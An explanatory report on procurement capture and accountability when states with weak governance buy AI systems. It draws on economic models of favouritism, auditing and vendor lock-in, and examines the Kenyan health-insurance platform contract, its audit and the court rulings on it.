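# Procurement capture and accountability when states with weak governance buy AI systems

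## Buying AI with public money: the steps, and where capture enters

Governments have begun to buy artificial intelligence through public procurement, the process by which they buy goods, services and works from private firms. Their purchases include software that flags suspicious insurance claims, ranks households for welfare payments, reads number plates for the police or answers pupils' questions. Some of these governments have few staff who can specify or test such a system, and few auditors who can examine the deal afterwards. They can end up tied to one supplier, paying too much, or using an untested system. Sometimes the cause is procurement capture, in which suppliers or officials shape the specification, the award or the contract terms to serve themselves rather than the public. The same problems can also arise without anyone intending harm.

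The usual safeguards are open tendering, independent audits, and the conditions that lenders and aid agencies attach to their money. Most of the evidence on these concerns roads, medicines, office supplies and ordinary government IT, so each finding needs a separate argument before it can be applied to AI.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) adopt a broad definition of AI, which covers any digital system that performs "tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". Three kinds of product matter most for welfare, policing and schools. Predictive scoring systems estimate something about a person or a transaction from past records. One example is the proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as its roof or toilet. Recognition systems match faces or number plates from cameras against a list. Language-model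 assistants are chatbots that write and answer questions in ordinary language. Some proxy means tests are plain regressions, a long-established statistical method, but they belong here because the buyer must still rely on predictions about people that it cannot easily check one by one.

### How much money, and how much bribery

Public procurement came to $11 trillion in 2018, or 12 percent of world GDP, according to the World Bank's *How large is public procurement?*. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that presses governments to publish their contracts, gives $13 trillion in *How governments spend*, based on its own 2020 study. Neither total is firm. Some estimates start from national accounts and others add up contracts, and the World Bank's *The size matters* reports figures for China that range from 4 percent of GDP to almost 35 percent. Poor countries spend about as large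 a share of GDP on procurement as rich ones, with low-income countries averaging 13 percent and high-income countries 14 percent.

AI is still a small part of public contract spending. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) reports that US federal agencies have committed $5.6 billion to AI projects. Outsiders could not calculate a similar figure for most governments, because start dates, end dates and values were public for only 4 percent of the world's contract spending, according to the 2020 study.

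The most quoted figure on corruption comes from a report on foreign bribery by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, OECD (2014), which found that the bribe was meant to win a public contract in 57 percent of 427 cases concluded between February 1999 and June 2014. Each case is one sanction against one person or company, so a single scheme can appear several times. Only 17 countries had concluded any cases, and the report warns against extrapolating because some countries enforce the law far more than others. The *Non-Binding Guidelines on the Adoption and Use of Technologies to Combat Corruption*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), nevertheless apply the 57 percent to foreign bribes in general, which would include those never detected. The problem was also not limited to poor countries, since the officials in 43 percent of the cases came from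 countries with high or very high human development.

### From need to renewal

Transparency International's *Anti-corruption across the procurement cycle* (2024) divides a purchase into preparation, choice of supplier, and contract management. Nine smaller steps show more exactly where things go wrong. The example used here is a public health-insurance fund that wants software to flag suspicious claims from clinics. Most of the risks below appear in the OECD's *Reforming Public Procurement*, which covers all kinds of purchases, and they apply to the claims software with little change.

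First, the fund decides what it needs. Capture can enter here, before any document exists, if a seller who has been courting the director persuades the fund that it needs AI when it actually needs claims clerks. Next, the fund sets a budget. If the only cost estimate comes from the seller, it may show a low first-year cost and leave out later subscription and retraining costs.

The specification states what bidders must offer. If only one product meets a requirement, that requirement decides the winner, even if every later step is formally fair. For example, the fund might require a claims engine already running at two national insurers, which perhaps only one firm in the world has. An official with no engineers to consult can write such a requirement innocently, by copying a brochure. Bidders may also pay to see the specification early.

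At the tender stage, the fund chooses how to invite offers. In an open tender, it advertises the contract and any qualified supplier may bid. In a direct award, it gives the contract to a chosen supplier without competition, which procurement laws commonly allow in emergencies or where only one firm can do the job. Officials who want a direct award can claim a false emergency, or split one purchase into several that are each too small to require competition. Bidders can also collude to rig an open tender, by taking turns to win or by submitting offers designed to lose.

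A committee then evaluates the bids. One member may be hoping for a job with a bidder. AI creates another opportunity for capture. If the committee scores a demonstration that the seller ran on data it chose, the seller has largely decided the score.

The contract settles the price, the duration, and who owns the data and the code. An official who favors the supplier can leave out the right to inspect the system or to move the data elsewhere, and a secrecy clause can hide the omission. During delivery, the supplier may substitute a weaker product. A supplier that won with a low price may also recover the difference through amendments that grant more money and time, which supervisors who share in the gain will sign.

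Payment should follow delivery, and capture can consist of paying first. The OECD's list includes invoices for goods that never arrived. For AI projects, the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises governments to tie payment to tested functions and to results once the system goes live. That calls for an acceptance test, a trial on the buyer's own data that a system must pass before the buyer pays for it or uses it.

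The last step is renewal, when the fund can return to the market, at least on paper. If its claims history is stored in one firm's format, changing supplier may cost so much that the fund must accept that firm's terms. This is vendor lock-in, and the firm can charge more when leaving costs more. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to write exit rights into the first contract: open interfaces, full access to the data and help with the handover. A bad record seldom keeps a firm out of the next round. Of the 427 foreign bribery cases, 2 ended in debarment, a ban on bidding for public contracts.

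### Open tenders with one bidder

An open tender can still draw only one bid. Researchers often treat this outcome, called single bidding, as a sign of corruption risk. In the Dominican Republic, the procurement agency monitors every purchase in real time for 21 warning signs, and *Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024) reports that open procedures rose from 94 percent of the total in 2020 to 96 percent. Yet 60 percent of tenders still drew only one bid in 2023, down from 63 percent.

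A single bid is weak evidence of corruption by itself. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) lists innocent causes, such as few suppliers, a remote location, badly designed tender documents, and too little effort to reach firms. Favouritism or collusion can produce the same pattern, and suspicion is more reasonable where the market has plenty of sellers. Salazar adds that an indicator that flags 90 percent of procedures is probably producing many false alarms. Both cautions apply strongly to AI, because few firms can supply a national claims engine, and fewer still a chatbot that works well in a small country's language. A single bid for such a system is therefore weaker evidence of corruption than a single bid for printer paper, which many firms can supply.

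### Theft and incompetence

A specification copied from a vendor's brochure and one written in return for a bribe can lead to the same contract, and an auditor who has only the contract may be unable to tell which happened. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) uses the term "active waste" for overspending that benefits the decision-maker, as with a bribe, and "passive waste" for overspending that benefits no official, such as that caused by error or red tape.

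They also found a way to measure the two kinds of waste, using Italian data on 6,068 purchases of 21 standard goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. In 2000 Italy had set up a national purchasing agency, Consip, which offered many of these goods at prices it had negotiated centrally. A hospital manager who overpays for laptops in return for a kickback has a reason to avoid Consip, because switching would end the kickback. A hospital that overpays because its staff don't know the going price or have too much paperwork would only gain by switching. So if the buyers who pay most are also the ones who turn to Consip, their overspending is probably passive.

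Italian ministries paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies such as universities, according to the working paper by Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008), and central bodies were also more likely to buy through Consip, the national purchasing agency. The researchers estimated that passive waste made up 83 percent of total waste. Italy would have saved 21 percent of this spending if every body had paid what the cheapest tenth paid, according to a summary in FREE Policy Briefs, a series from a network of economics institutes. The law obliged ministries to use Consip for longer than it obliged other bodies. Ministries could get around the rule by claiming special requirements, but some of their use of Consip may still reflect the obligation rather than choice.

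The 83 percent figure comes from purchases of desks, phones and paper in a rich country with working courts, so it should not be applied to AI purchases in poorer states. For AI, the passive share could be larger, because officials know less about what they are buying, or smaller, because an inflated price is easier to hide when no two contracts are alike.

The distinction between theft and incompetence still matters for AI because the remedies differ. Theft calls for investigators, separated duties and less discretion for any one official. Incompetence calls for training, expert help and good information about prices, and extra rules against theft can make it worse by adding red tape. Lotti and Spagnolo (2022), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, used the same Italian data and found that once Consip had entered a market, bodies that kept buying elsewhere also paid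 less, by 17.7 percent. The savings went mostly to less competent buyers and were mostly on complex goods such as laptops and projectors. They persisted when no Consip deal was on offer, so the likely cause is that buyers could now see what a well-informed purchaser had paid. To get the same benefit for AI, governments would have to publish contract prices in comparable units, such as the cost per claim screened.

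### Which states are weak buyers

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In procurement, that includes having staff who can specify, test and manage what it buys. A state with weak governance, as the term is used here, is one with low capacity. One published measure is the Human Capital Index, which scores countries on the health and schooling a child can expect. A World Bank analysis of procurement law split countries into two halves by their 2018 scores on the index, and argued that the level of regulation should depend on public sector capacity.

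The index is a rough proxy because it measures a population, while a purchase depends on a handful of people in one office. Rich states are short of specialists too. In France, only 39 percent of staff at contracting authorities had qualifications specific to public purchasing, according to a 2015 study cited by FREE Policy Briefs. Auditors, prosecutors and researchers have most closely examined purchases in states that differ widely. Albania is a small country seeking to join the European Union, while Indonesia has more than 270 million people. Telangana is an Indian state that runs its own welfare schemes. Procurement accounts for 26 percent of GDP in Kenya and more than 20 percent in South Africa. A remedy that suits one of these states may be unnecessary in another, or may demand more than its staff can do.

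### Why AI is harder to buy than desks

In the Italian data, the standard deviation of prices within a year was 73 percent of the average price even for desks, partly because some desks were better than others. A buyer can still count desks on delivery and sit at one. Ordinary software is harder to check, but a payroll program follows rules that the buyer can write down, and a tester can confirm that it computes the tax correctly. When a system scores claims for fraud, nobody knows the right answer for a claim until somebody investigates it.

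The system's performance also depends on local data. Developers fit the model to records from another place, and the buyer's clinics may code treatments differently or keep worse records. Even if the model's error rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are correct changes with the fraud rate. Suppose a system catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. Where 10 percent of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 claims produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so two flags in three are right. Where 1 percent are fraudulent, the same system produces 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85 percent of the flagged claims are honest. The seller's accuracy figures could be true in both countries. Only a test on the buyer's own claims would reveal the difference, and the fund needs staff who can design one.

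AI systems also change after delivery. The supplier may update the model, and the conditions it was built for change too, for example as clinics learn which claims get flagged. A system that passed its acceptance test in March may behave differently in September, so the buyer has to keep testing the system for as long as it uses it.

Finally, the seller usually keeps the model on its own servers. The fund sends its claims there and gets scores back, and it may never be able to inspect the model that produced them. The seller could also use a customer's records to improve a product it sells to others. *What Makes AI Vendor Deals Different*, by the US law firm Ward and Smith, lists data use and model training first among the risks that ordinary online software contracts were never designed for. Among other concerns, Kenya's auditor-general raised questions about control over the national health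 platform. A government can avoid some of these problems by running a published model on its own machines, but a weak buyer lacks the engineers to do that.

*Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, advises that where the supplier controls the model's design and updates, the supplier's obligations should reflect that control. Getting such a clause takes legal skill and some bargaining power, and a ministry negotiating with a large foreign supplier may have little of either.

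## Theory: favouritism, lock-in and quality nobody can check

A ministry that buys claims software relies on an official to pick the supplier, a contract to hold the supplier to its promises, and the ability to leave if the service disappoints. Economists have modelled how each of these can fail, but they were studying weapons, prisons and bank accounts, not AI, so their assumptions need as much attention as their results.

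### An official who knows more than the public

Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *Auction Design and Favoritism*, model a government choosing between two firms through an official. Each firm has either low or high costs, and only that firm knows which. One firm's product is better, and the government cannot see which, but the official may find out. The official gains nothing personally from good quality.

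Suppose for a moment that the official is honest and everyone knows the firms' costs. The government should then pay extra for the better product if

gain in quality > (1 + λ) × extra cost,

where λ is the harm that taxes do to the economy for each dollar they raise. If λ is 0.3 and the better claims engine costs $2 million more, it has to be worth at least $2.6 million more to the public. Laffont (1998), in *Competition, Information, and Development*, quotes estimates of 0.3 to 0.5 for most industrial countries and 1.2 for Malaysia, which would raise the bar to $4.4 million. Such estimates depend heavily on method, but a state that collects taxes badly has some reason to pay less for quality even if nobody is corrupt.

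When only a firm knows its own costs, a low-cost firm can claim to be a high-cost one and keep the difference. The government limits this by letting high-cost firms win less often, so quality decides the award less often too. The low-cost firm still keeps some profit, but only if it wins, so it has a reason to bribe the official.

The effect of a bribe depends on whether anyone can check the official's report. Laffont and Tirole call a report that nobody can check "soft" information. The official can claim that either product is better, and gains as much from a false claim as from a true one. The government therefore learns nothing from the report and does best to ignore it, treating the two firms alike and choosing on cost. If it can only sign fixed-price contracts, the lowest bidder wins whatever the quality. Ignoring the report stops the favouritism, but the public loses the better product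 in cases where an honest official would have identified it.

"Hard" information is evidence the government can verify, such as test results, so the official can hide it but cannot invent it. Suppose the official has ties to only one bidder, perhaps a local reseller, while the other bidder is foreign. Laffont and Tirole propose that when costs are equal and the official presents no evidence about quality, the outsider should win. Hiding a test that the outsider passed would then gain the reseller nothing. In their model this removes all the loss from favouritism, though they suspect the result would weaken if firms' costs could take many values, because exact ties would almost never occur. If the official can take bribes from either firm, the government should pay the official for evidence where the quality gap is large, and move towards an even-handed, price-based award where it is small.

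A demonstration that a vendor runs on its own data is close to soft information, while an acceptance test comes closer to hard information.

Officials can also tilt a tender before any bid arrives, by choosing how much weight to give price and quality. When US states made electric utilities buy power through competitive bidding, Virginia Power based 70 percent of the score on economic factors, while Boston Edison based 25 percent on price and a little more on related terms. Laffont and Tirole did not model the choice of weights, but they expected the same principles to apply.

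An official can cost the state money even without favouring a particular bidder. Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, in *Corruption and Competition in Public Market Auctions*, study an official who sells a bidder the chance to change its bid. This mainly helps firms collude on price, presumably because a firm gains little by undercutting a rival that can pay to revise its bid afterwards. A tender with several bidders can therefore still produce a high price.

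Several remedies depend on capacity that a weak state lacks. Laffont and Tirole describe how the US Air Force had one body rate bids, another choose the winner and a third check that competition took place. This requires several technically competent bodies that do not collude. Losing bidders can police a tender by complaining, but some stay silent for fear of unfair treatment in later tenders. In US defence contracting, many who did protest took large payments from the winner to drop the case.

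The model is least reliable where nobody in government can judge the bids. Laffont and Tirole assume that even the worse product is worth buying, so awarding on price alone is safe, if sometimes second best. But one of the fraud detectors might be worthless, and awarding on price alone would tend to select it because a useless product is usually the cheapest to make.

### Auditors who can be bought

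Governments often hire a supervisor to check on the contractor. Laffont and N'Guessan (1999), in *Competition and corruption in an agency relationship*, study what happens when the supervisor takes bribes.

Suppose a contractor can deliver a system for $44 million under a contract that pays $50 million, because the ministry believes the contractor's costs are high. An auditor who reports the true cost would eliminate the contractor's $6 million profit, so the contractor will spend up to $6 million to keep the auditor quiet. But secret payments waste money on intermediaries and awkward gifts. If the contractor has to spend $1.50 to give the auditor a benefit worth $1, the auditor can get at most $4 million. A $4 million reward for an honest report would therefore be enough to counter the bribe.

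Some supervisors are easier to corrupt than others. A government that cannot tell them apart must either offer everyone the reward needed to keep the most corruptible honest, or accept that some will take bribes. According to Laffont, accepting some bribery is more often the cheaper policy in developing countries, where public money costs more to raise. The government could instead remove officials' discretion altogether and always take the lowest offer.

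More competition does not always reduce bribery in this model. The government has two ways to limit a contractor's profit: supervising it, and reimbursing part of its costs so that it gains less from having low costs. More competition makes it more likely that tolerating some bribery is the cheapest policy if the two methods work better together, and less likely if one can replace the other.

Laffont still thought competition especially valuable in poor countries. Their governments cannot reliably audit a contractor's costs, which pushes them towards fixed-price contracts, and a fixed price leaves a low-cost firm with a large profit. An auction cuts that profit, and the saving is larger where the government knows less. However, the same governments also find it harder to attract bidders. Both points apply fairly directly to AI, which vendors often sell for a fixed subscription fee that reveals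 nothing about their costs.

He also ran a regression on 26 African observations. Corruption was lower in countries that imported more relative to GDP, and higher in those that received more aid. Donors may give more to worse-off countries, so the aid result is weak evidence that aid causes corruption.

All of this assumes that the supervisor can discover the truth. An auditor with no engineers can check whether the insurance fund paid the right invoice but not whether the fraud scores are any good, so a supplier with a poor model has no need to bribe the auditor.

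### Quality that the contract leaves out

An honest official and an honest auditor can still enforce only what the contract contains. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should contract out a service and when it should provide the service itself. In their model the provider can put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* goes into improvements worth *β(i)* after their own cost. The public benefit *B* and the provider's cost *C*, before counting the effort itself, are

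B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e).

The contract covers a basic service, worth B₀ and costing C₀, but it cannot specify either kind of change in advance. Society does best if the provider keeps cutting costs until one more dollar of effort saves one dollar net of the harm to quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, and keeps investing in improvements until β′(i) = 1.

A private contractor departs from this in two ways. It can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, so it cuts costs too far, until c′(e) = 1. It earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor invests too little in improvements, stopping at ½β′(i) = 1. A public employee needs permission for either change and receives at most half of any gain, so does too little of both. A contracted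 service is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. The government should provide the service itself if cost-cutting does serious harm and contractors have little advantage in making improvements.

In a proxy means test, the harm b(e) would include the poor households that the formula wrongly rejects. Suppose a contract requires the system to classify 90 percent of households correctly, in a country with 1 million households of which 100,000 are poor. The supplier could misclassify 50,000 poor households and 50,000 others and still meet the target, while rejecting half of the households the program is meant to help. Data from remote villages probably cost the most to collect, so a supplier looking for savings might stop collecting there first, and the contract would not prevent it.

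The ministry could write a maximum error rate for poor households into the contract. Hart and colleagues similarly argue that private supply works well for weapons because, although cutting costs could ruin a weapon, the buyer can demand that it meet well-specified performance requirements. To check a welfare-scoring system against its error limit, though, the ministry would have to pay for a new household survey and keep the results from the supplier until the test. Competition offers little help after the award, because families applying for welfare cannot choose which algorithm scores them and so cannot leave a bad supplier for a rival.

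The paper's evidence comes from US prisons and is thin. Over fifteen months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to detain immigrants by underbidding a rival, partly on wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire but still allowed ESMOR to employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them.

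Weak enforcement may be the larger problem for poorer states. *Enforcement, Regulation and Development* (Laffont, 2001) models a regulator that decides how much to spend on enforcement. The less it spends, the more likely the firm is to escape its obligations through renegotiation. In the model, spending on enforcement falls as proneness to corruption rises, and Laffont found the same relationship in data. A contract clause on error rates that protects a rich state may therefore do very little for a poor one.

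Corruption also affects whether governments contract out at all. Hart and colleagues suppose that a politician can sell the contract cheaply to a chosen firm without competitive bidding. The winner then bargains alone with the government and can expect half of the value the project creates, so firms would pay bribes of up to that amount to be chosen. A public manager would pay nothing for the job because the government can replace them before work starts. A corrupt politician therefore prefers to contract out even if in-house provision would be better. A politician who wants to reward public-sector unions is biased towards in-house provision.

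All of this assumes that the government can judge quality but cannot prove it in court. A welfare ministry with no statisticians cannot judge it at all, which makes the contractor's incentives worse. The contractor will still cut costs, but it has no reason to improve the system, since the ministry would not pay for improvements it cannot notice. The result that private quality might be higher depends on those improvements, so it probably does not apply to such a ministry. In-house provision may not help either, because a ministry with nobody who can judge a model is unlikely to have anyone who can build one.

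### What a locked-in state pays

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) describes sellers who charge a "bargain" price to win a customer who will find it costly to leave, then a "rip-off" price later. The simplest version in the survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006) has two identical firms and two periods. The service costs c₁ to supply in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the buyer s. In the first period, firms cannot commit to a price for the second.

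In the second period, a rival can offer no less than its cost, c₂, and the buyer would also have to pay s to switch. The incumbent can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. In the first period, both firms know that winning is worth s later, so they bid the price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the buyer pays c₁ + c₂, which is the cost of the service.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier spends $10 million a year running a claims system, or $50 million over a five-year contract. Switching suppliers would cost the state $30 million for converting records, retraining staff and running two systems side by side, so the incumbent can charge up to $80 million at renewal. If several firms competed fully for the first contract, they would bid it down to $20 million, because the winner could recover the $30 million loss at renewal. The state would then pay $100 million over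 ten years. With a direct award, the supplier would have no reason to offer that discount, and the state would pay $130 million plus any mark-up on the first contract.

| How the state awarded the first contract | First five years | Renewal | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $20m | $80m | $100m |
| Competition in which bidders give up half of the later gain | $35m | $80m | $115m |
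| Direct award at cost | $50m | $80m | $130m |
| Direct award with a 20 percent mark-up | $60m | $80m | $140m |
| Full competition, moving costs only $10m | $40m | $60m | $100m |
| Direct award at cost, moving costs only $10m | $50m | $60m | $110m |

Exit rights that make switching suppliers cheaper save $20 million after a direct award and nothing after a fully competitive one, since bidders would already have returned that money in the first round. States that skipped the competition therefore have the most to gain from exit rights. Skipping it also makes bribery more tempting, because a supplier could spend part of the extra $30 million it would receive at renewal, as well as anything it makes on the first contract, on securing a direct award.

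In practice, bidders are unlikely to give up the whole $30 million. They may lack the cash to cover a large early loss, or may doubt that the government will renew. If changing supplier cost $60 million, full competition would require the supplier to pay the state $10 million to take the system. Farrell and Klemperer name such negative prices as one limit on early discounts. They add that firms may spend the expected gain on marketing, in which case the customer never gets it back. According to Klemperer, most models imply that switching costs raise firms' profits, and the limited laboratory evidence suggests the same.

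A cap on the renewal price would not fully solve the problem, because a supplier can also exploit a locked-in customer by letting quality fall. An AI supplier could do this quietly, for example by retraining the model less often.

Farrell and Klemperer assume that buyers know the quality of every product before they buy. A ministry that cannot judge bids may choose the $20 million offer, get a system that barely works, and then have to pay either $80 million to keep it or $30 million to switch. It may also not know how much switching would cost. If the incumbent persuades it that the figure is $50 million, the incumbent can raise the renewal price to $100 million. Where no rival could run the service, the supplier can charge as much as the ministry would pay to keep processing claims.

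### Predictions that evidence can test

Favouritism should show up in the parts of a bid that outsiders cannot check. A favoured winner would charge more than its rivals but win on quality marks that the committee cannot document. A better product would produce the same scores, so telling the two cases apart would require evaluation minutes or a later test of the system. Rules that remove officials' discretion should help most with standard goods and least where quality varies widely. The economist Erica Bosio and colleagues model a related trade-off, in which the value of such rules depends on state capacity.

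Audits are likely to catch inflated invoices more often than poor accuracy, unless the auditors can test the system. They are also likely to work less well where auditors gain little from reporting honestly.

If suppliers skimp on whatever the contract doesn't specify, deployed systems should meet their stated targets but fail on things the contract doesn't mention, such as accuracy for the poorest households. Failures spread evenly across specified and unspecified functions would suggest incompetence instead.

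The lock-in model implies that incumbents will usually win renewals, and at higher prices for the same service. US federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s provide an early test. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, found that agencies were likely to buy from the incumbent vendor, and that incompatibility with the machines they already owned influenced the choice. A companion paper, *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein 1995), found that long experience with an incumbent helped to explain when agencies skipped competition. These agencies had far more expertise than a weak state's ministry, so lock-in probably does not require a weak buyer.

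A sharp price rise at renewal is poor evidence of corruption, because it also follows a fully competitive first round. The first price is better evidence, but an auditor could easily misread it. A direct award at $50 million looks fair if the supplier's cost is also $50 million, even though competition would have brought the price down to $20 million. Free or very cheap pilots also fit the model, but they are a bargain only if other firms could have made the same offer.

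A lender that insists on an open tender for the first contract could save the state up to $30 million in this example if at least two capable firms bid. If only one firm bids, it has as little reason to offer a discount as it would under a direct award.

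## Audit reports: health platforms in Kenya and Ghana

Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, depends on a digital platform run by a private consortium. The platform registers patients, verifies their identity, processes hospitals' claims and handles payments. The contract price is Sh104.8 billion, or about $810 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. Most of the platform is ordinary software, so the case is not evidence of how accurately an AI model scores claims. A government buying AI for its insurer would still have to settle who owns the system, how the supplier earns its money and what it would cost to leave the contract.

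The terms became public through Kenya's supreme audit institution, the Office of the Auditor-General, which independently examines government accounts. Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu signed its *Report of the Auditor-General on State Department for Medical Services* on 27 December 2024. The report covers the year to June 2024 and includes six findings on the platform.

### What the auditors found in the contract

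The health ministry chose the consortium through "specially permitted procurement", a legal route for exceptional cases that bypasses open tender. The auditors treated this as direct sourcing and concluded that it broke the constitution's requirement for fair, transparent and competitive purchasing. The ministry's medical services department had also left the platform out of its procurement plan and medium-term budget, although the price nearly equalled the department's whole budget of Sh105.6 billion for that year.

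The contract did not specify how many health facilities would receive the system. It set aside Sh7.0 billion for training, support and customer education but did not specify how many health workers would be trained. If the consortium stopped after connecting half the country's clinics, the ministry would struggle to prove that the consortium had delivered too little.

The ministry was buying software as a service, in which users connect to a system on the consortium's servers. The consortium keeps the software and all intellectual property in it, and only the infrastructure passes to the state. When the contract ends, Kenya could own equipment but have no right to the programs that process its claims.

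Gathungu's office also objected to a clause that it read as a ban on developing any system with similar functions. The wording only forbids the ministry and other health agencies from accessing the platform to build a competing product, a common term in commercial software subscriptions. Kenya could arguably commission a rival from scratch. However, engineers planning a replacement would need to study how the current system handles claims and records, and the consortium could argue that this breaches the clause.

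Disputes go to arbitration under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, but the auditors wanted them to go to Kenya's procurement review board. Their legal argument is debatable, because that board mainly hears complaints about tenders and foreign investors often insist on arbitration abroad. The practical concern is stronger, because a poor state must pay for lawyers in London to enforce a contract about clinics at home.

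The ministry's record in commercial disputes gives it reason to avoid another. In 1995 it agreed to buy malaria drugs and equipment for Sh1.2 billion, then paid late. The supplier sued and won Sh1.9 billion. Interest had raised the debt to Sh15.3 billion by June 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor General's Summary Report on National Government 2024/2025* (2026). Court awards against the department totalled Sh68.4 billion, and it could produce supporting legal letters for only a quarter of that sum.

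The auditors could not confirm that the platform was value for money. This does not show that Kenya overpaid, because they had no competing bid or similar system to compare the price with. Expensive lock-in is likely because the contract was awarded without competition and the consortium owns the software, but the cost will be known only when the state tries to renew or leave the contract.

### How fees on claims pay for the platform

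The consortium proposed to recover its money over ten years through three charges: 2.5 percent of members' contributions to the insurer, 5 percent of health facilities' claims, and 1.5 percent for a track-and-trace service, which follows medical products through the supply chain. The money would go daily or weekly into an escrow account held by a jointly chosen agent. The auditors noted that the contract did not disclose who could sign for the account.

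The consortium projected Sh111.0 billion in revenue, only Sh6.2 billion more than the contract price, so fees 6 percent below the projection would not cover the price. The auditors found no baseline survey to support the projection and no evidence that the government had consulted the public about the charges. They warned that the 5 percent fee would work like a service charge on patients.

The insurer later reduced its deduction from claims to 2 percent, capped at Sh5,000. If the cap applies to each claim, a hospital that bills Sh10,000 receives Sh9,800. A hospital that bills Sh400,000 receives Sh395,000, because the cap limits the deduction to Sh5,000 instead of Sh8,000.

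Three petitioners, including the surgeon Benjamin Gikenyi, challenged this fee in August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news report on the petition, they said the insurer had paid Sh60.7 billion in claims by July, so the fee could have raised more than Sh1.2 billion. The actual figure is probably lower, because the cap reduces the fee on large bills and the regulations behind the fee date only from 2025.

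The same estimate raises doubts about the consortium's original projection. The insurer began operating in October 2024, so Sh60.7 billion in claims by July 2026 is about Sh33 billion a year. Even at 5 percent, the charge on claims would yield under Sh1.7 billion a year, while the projection averages Sh11.1 billion. Most of the money would have to come from the other two charges or from very fast growth in claims. This is a rough calculation from the petitioners' figure, but a baseline survey would have let the ministry make a better one before signing.

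A supplier paid a percentage of each claim has a strong reason to keep claims moving, because its income stops if the system stops. It has less reason to catch fraud, because it can earn the same percentage on a fraudulent claim that gets through as on an honest one. A government that paid for an AI fraud detector this way would slightly reward the supplier for each fraud the detector missed.

The insurer does pursue fraud by other means. Its chief executive, Mercy Mwangangi, announced in August 2026 that it had recovered Sh278 million from facilities that agreed to repay fraudulent claims (Kamau, 2026, *SHA Recovers Millions as Health Facilities Admit to Fraudulent Claims*). Police and prosecutors were handling other cases. The recovered sum does not measure the platform's performance, because it excludes false claims the system may have blocked before payment and may include fraud that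 investigators found without it.

### The government's reply

Harry Kimtai, then the senior official at the medical services department, defended the choice of supplier, saying the government had vetted the consortium thoroughly (The Standard, *Safaricom-led consortium was vetted before approval, says PS Kimtai*). Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, leads the consortium, which also includes Apeiro Limited and Konvergenz Network Solutions.

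In August 2026, President William Ruto denied that the state had bought the system for Sh104 billion. He said the government had not purchased the technology outright but had "engaged investors who own the equipment" (Tongola, *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*).

Ruto is partly right about payment. Under the fee model, the consortium pays upfront and recovers the money over ten years, so no ministry pays Sh104.8 billion on delivery. But contributors and hospitals still fund the recovery, whether the government calls the arrangement a purchase or an investment.

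His remark about ownership supports the auditors' concern that the state will have little to keep. It also seems to conflict with the contract, under which the infrastructure passes to the state, though both could be true if the transfer comes later. A published transfer date would resolve the question.

### What the courts decided

In March 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye of the High Court upheld the contract. He accepted that the Treasury had approved the special procedure and that the ministry had issued a request for proposals, evaluated the bid and negotiated terms. The petitioners alleged fraud, partly because the final price differed from figures in early negotiations, but he found no proof of it. He also held that the ministry could assess the consortium's capacity as a group instead of firm by firm, allAfrica reported.

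The judge still found that the ministry had not properly documented its reasons for limiting competition and had not been transparent enough for a project of this size. He ordered it to improve transparency and accountability, file a compliance plan within 90 days and report every quarter for a year.

Mwamuye's ruling and the audit findings conflict on whether the procurement was lawful, and the court's view carries more weight on that question. But none of his reported reasons addresses the auditors' objections to the ownership terms or the missing number of facilities, which could make the contract a bad bargain even if it was lawful.

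The case also produced evidence that the auditors had not collected. Mwamuye found that the government had launched the new insurance scheme nationwide on 1 October 2024, before registration and digital functions were ready. In the early days, hospitals turned away patients who needed dialysis or cancer treatment. He held that the launch had violated the rights to health and human dignity. The ministry might have found the gaps earlier if it had run an acceptance test in a few counties, with real patients and claims, and made the national launch depend on the result.

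Limited state capacity was part of the problem. Kenya had created a Digital Health Agency by law in 2023, but when the ministry bought the platform itself, the agency was not yet operating and lacked the means to manage a project of this scale. Mwamuye thought the ministry's decision reasonable, because waiting for the agency would have delayed the health reforms. But it committed the state to a long contract before the agency could help negotiate or supervise it.

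By the time Judge Mwamuye ruled, cancelling the contract had become dangerous. More than 18.7 million people had joined the scheme by early 2025. According to The Standard, a lawyer defending the platform told the court that it was the only system connecting patients to health facilities, and that suspending it would cut millions of people off from essential care. Mwamuye also cited the risk of severe disruption when he declined to cancel the contract. Less than two years after the launch, the difficulty of switching had limited what the court was willing to order.

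The High Court first declined to suspend the 2 percent fee while the case continued, because the petitioners had not filed a sworn statement supporting their request, allAfrica reported. In a judgment reported on 24 November 2026, Justice Reuben Nyakundi declared the fee unconstitutional. The government had introduced it without adequate public participation, and the judge questioned how the government had set the rate and the cap. He also asked whether it should have obtained the Senate's agreement, since Kenya's county governments are responsible for health services.

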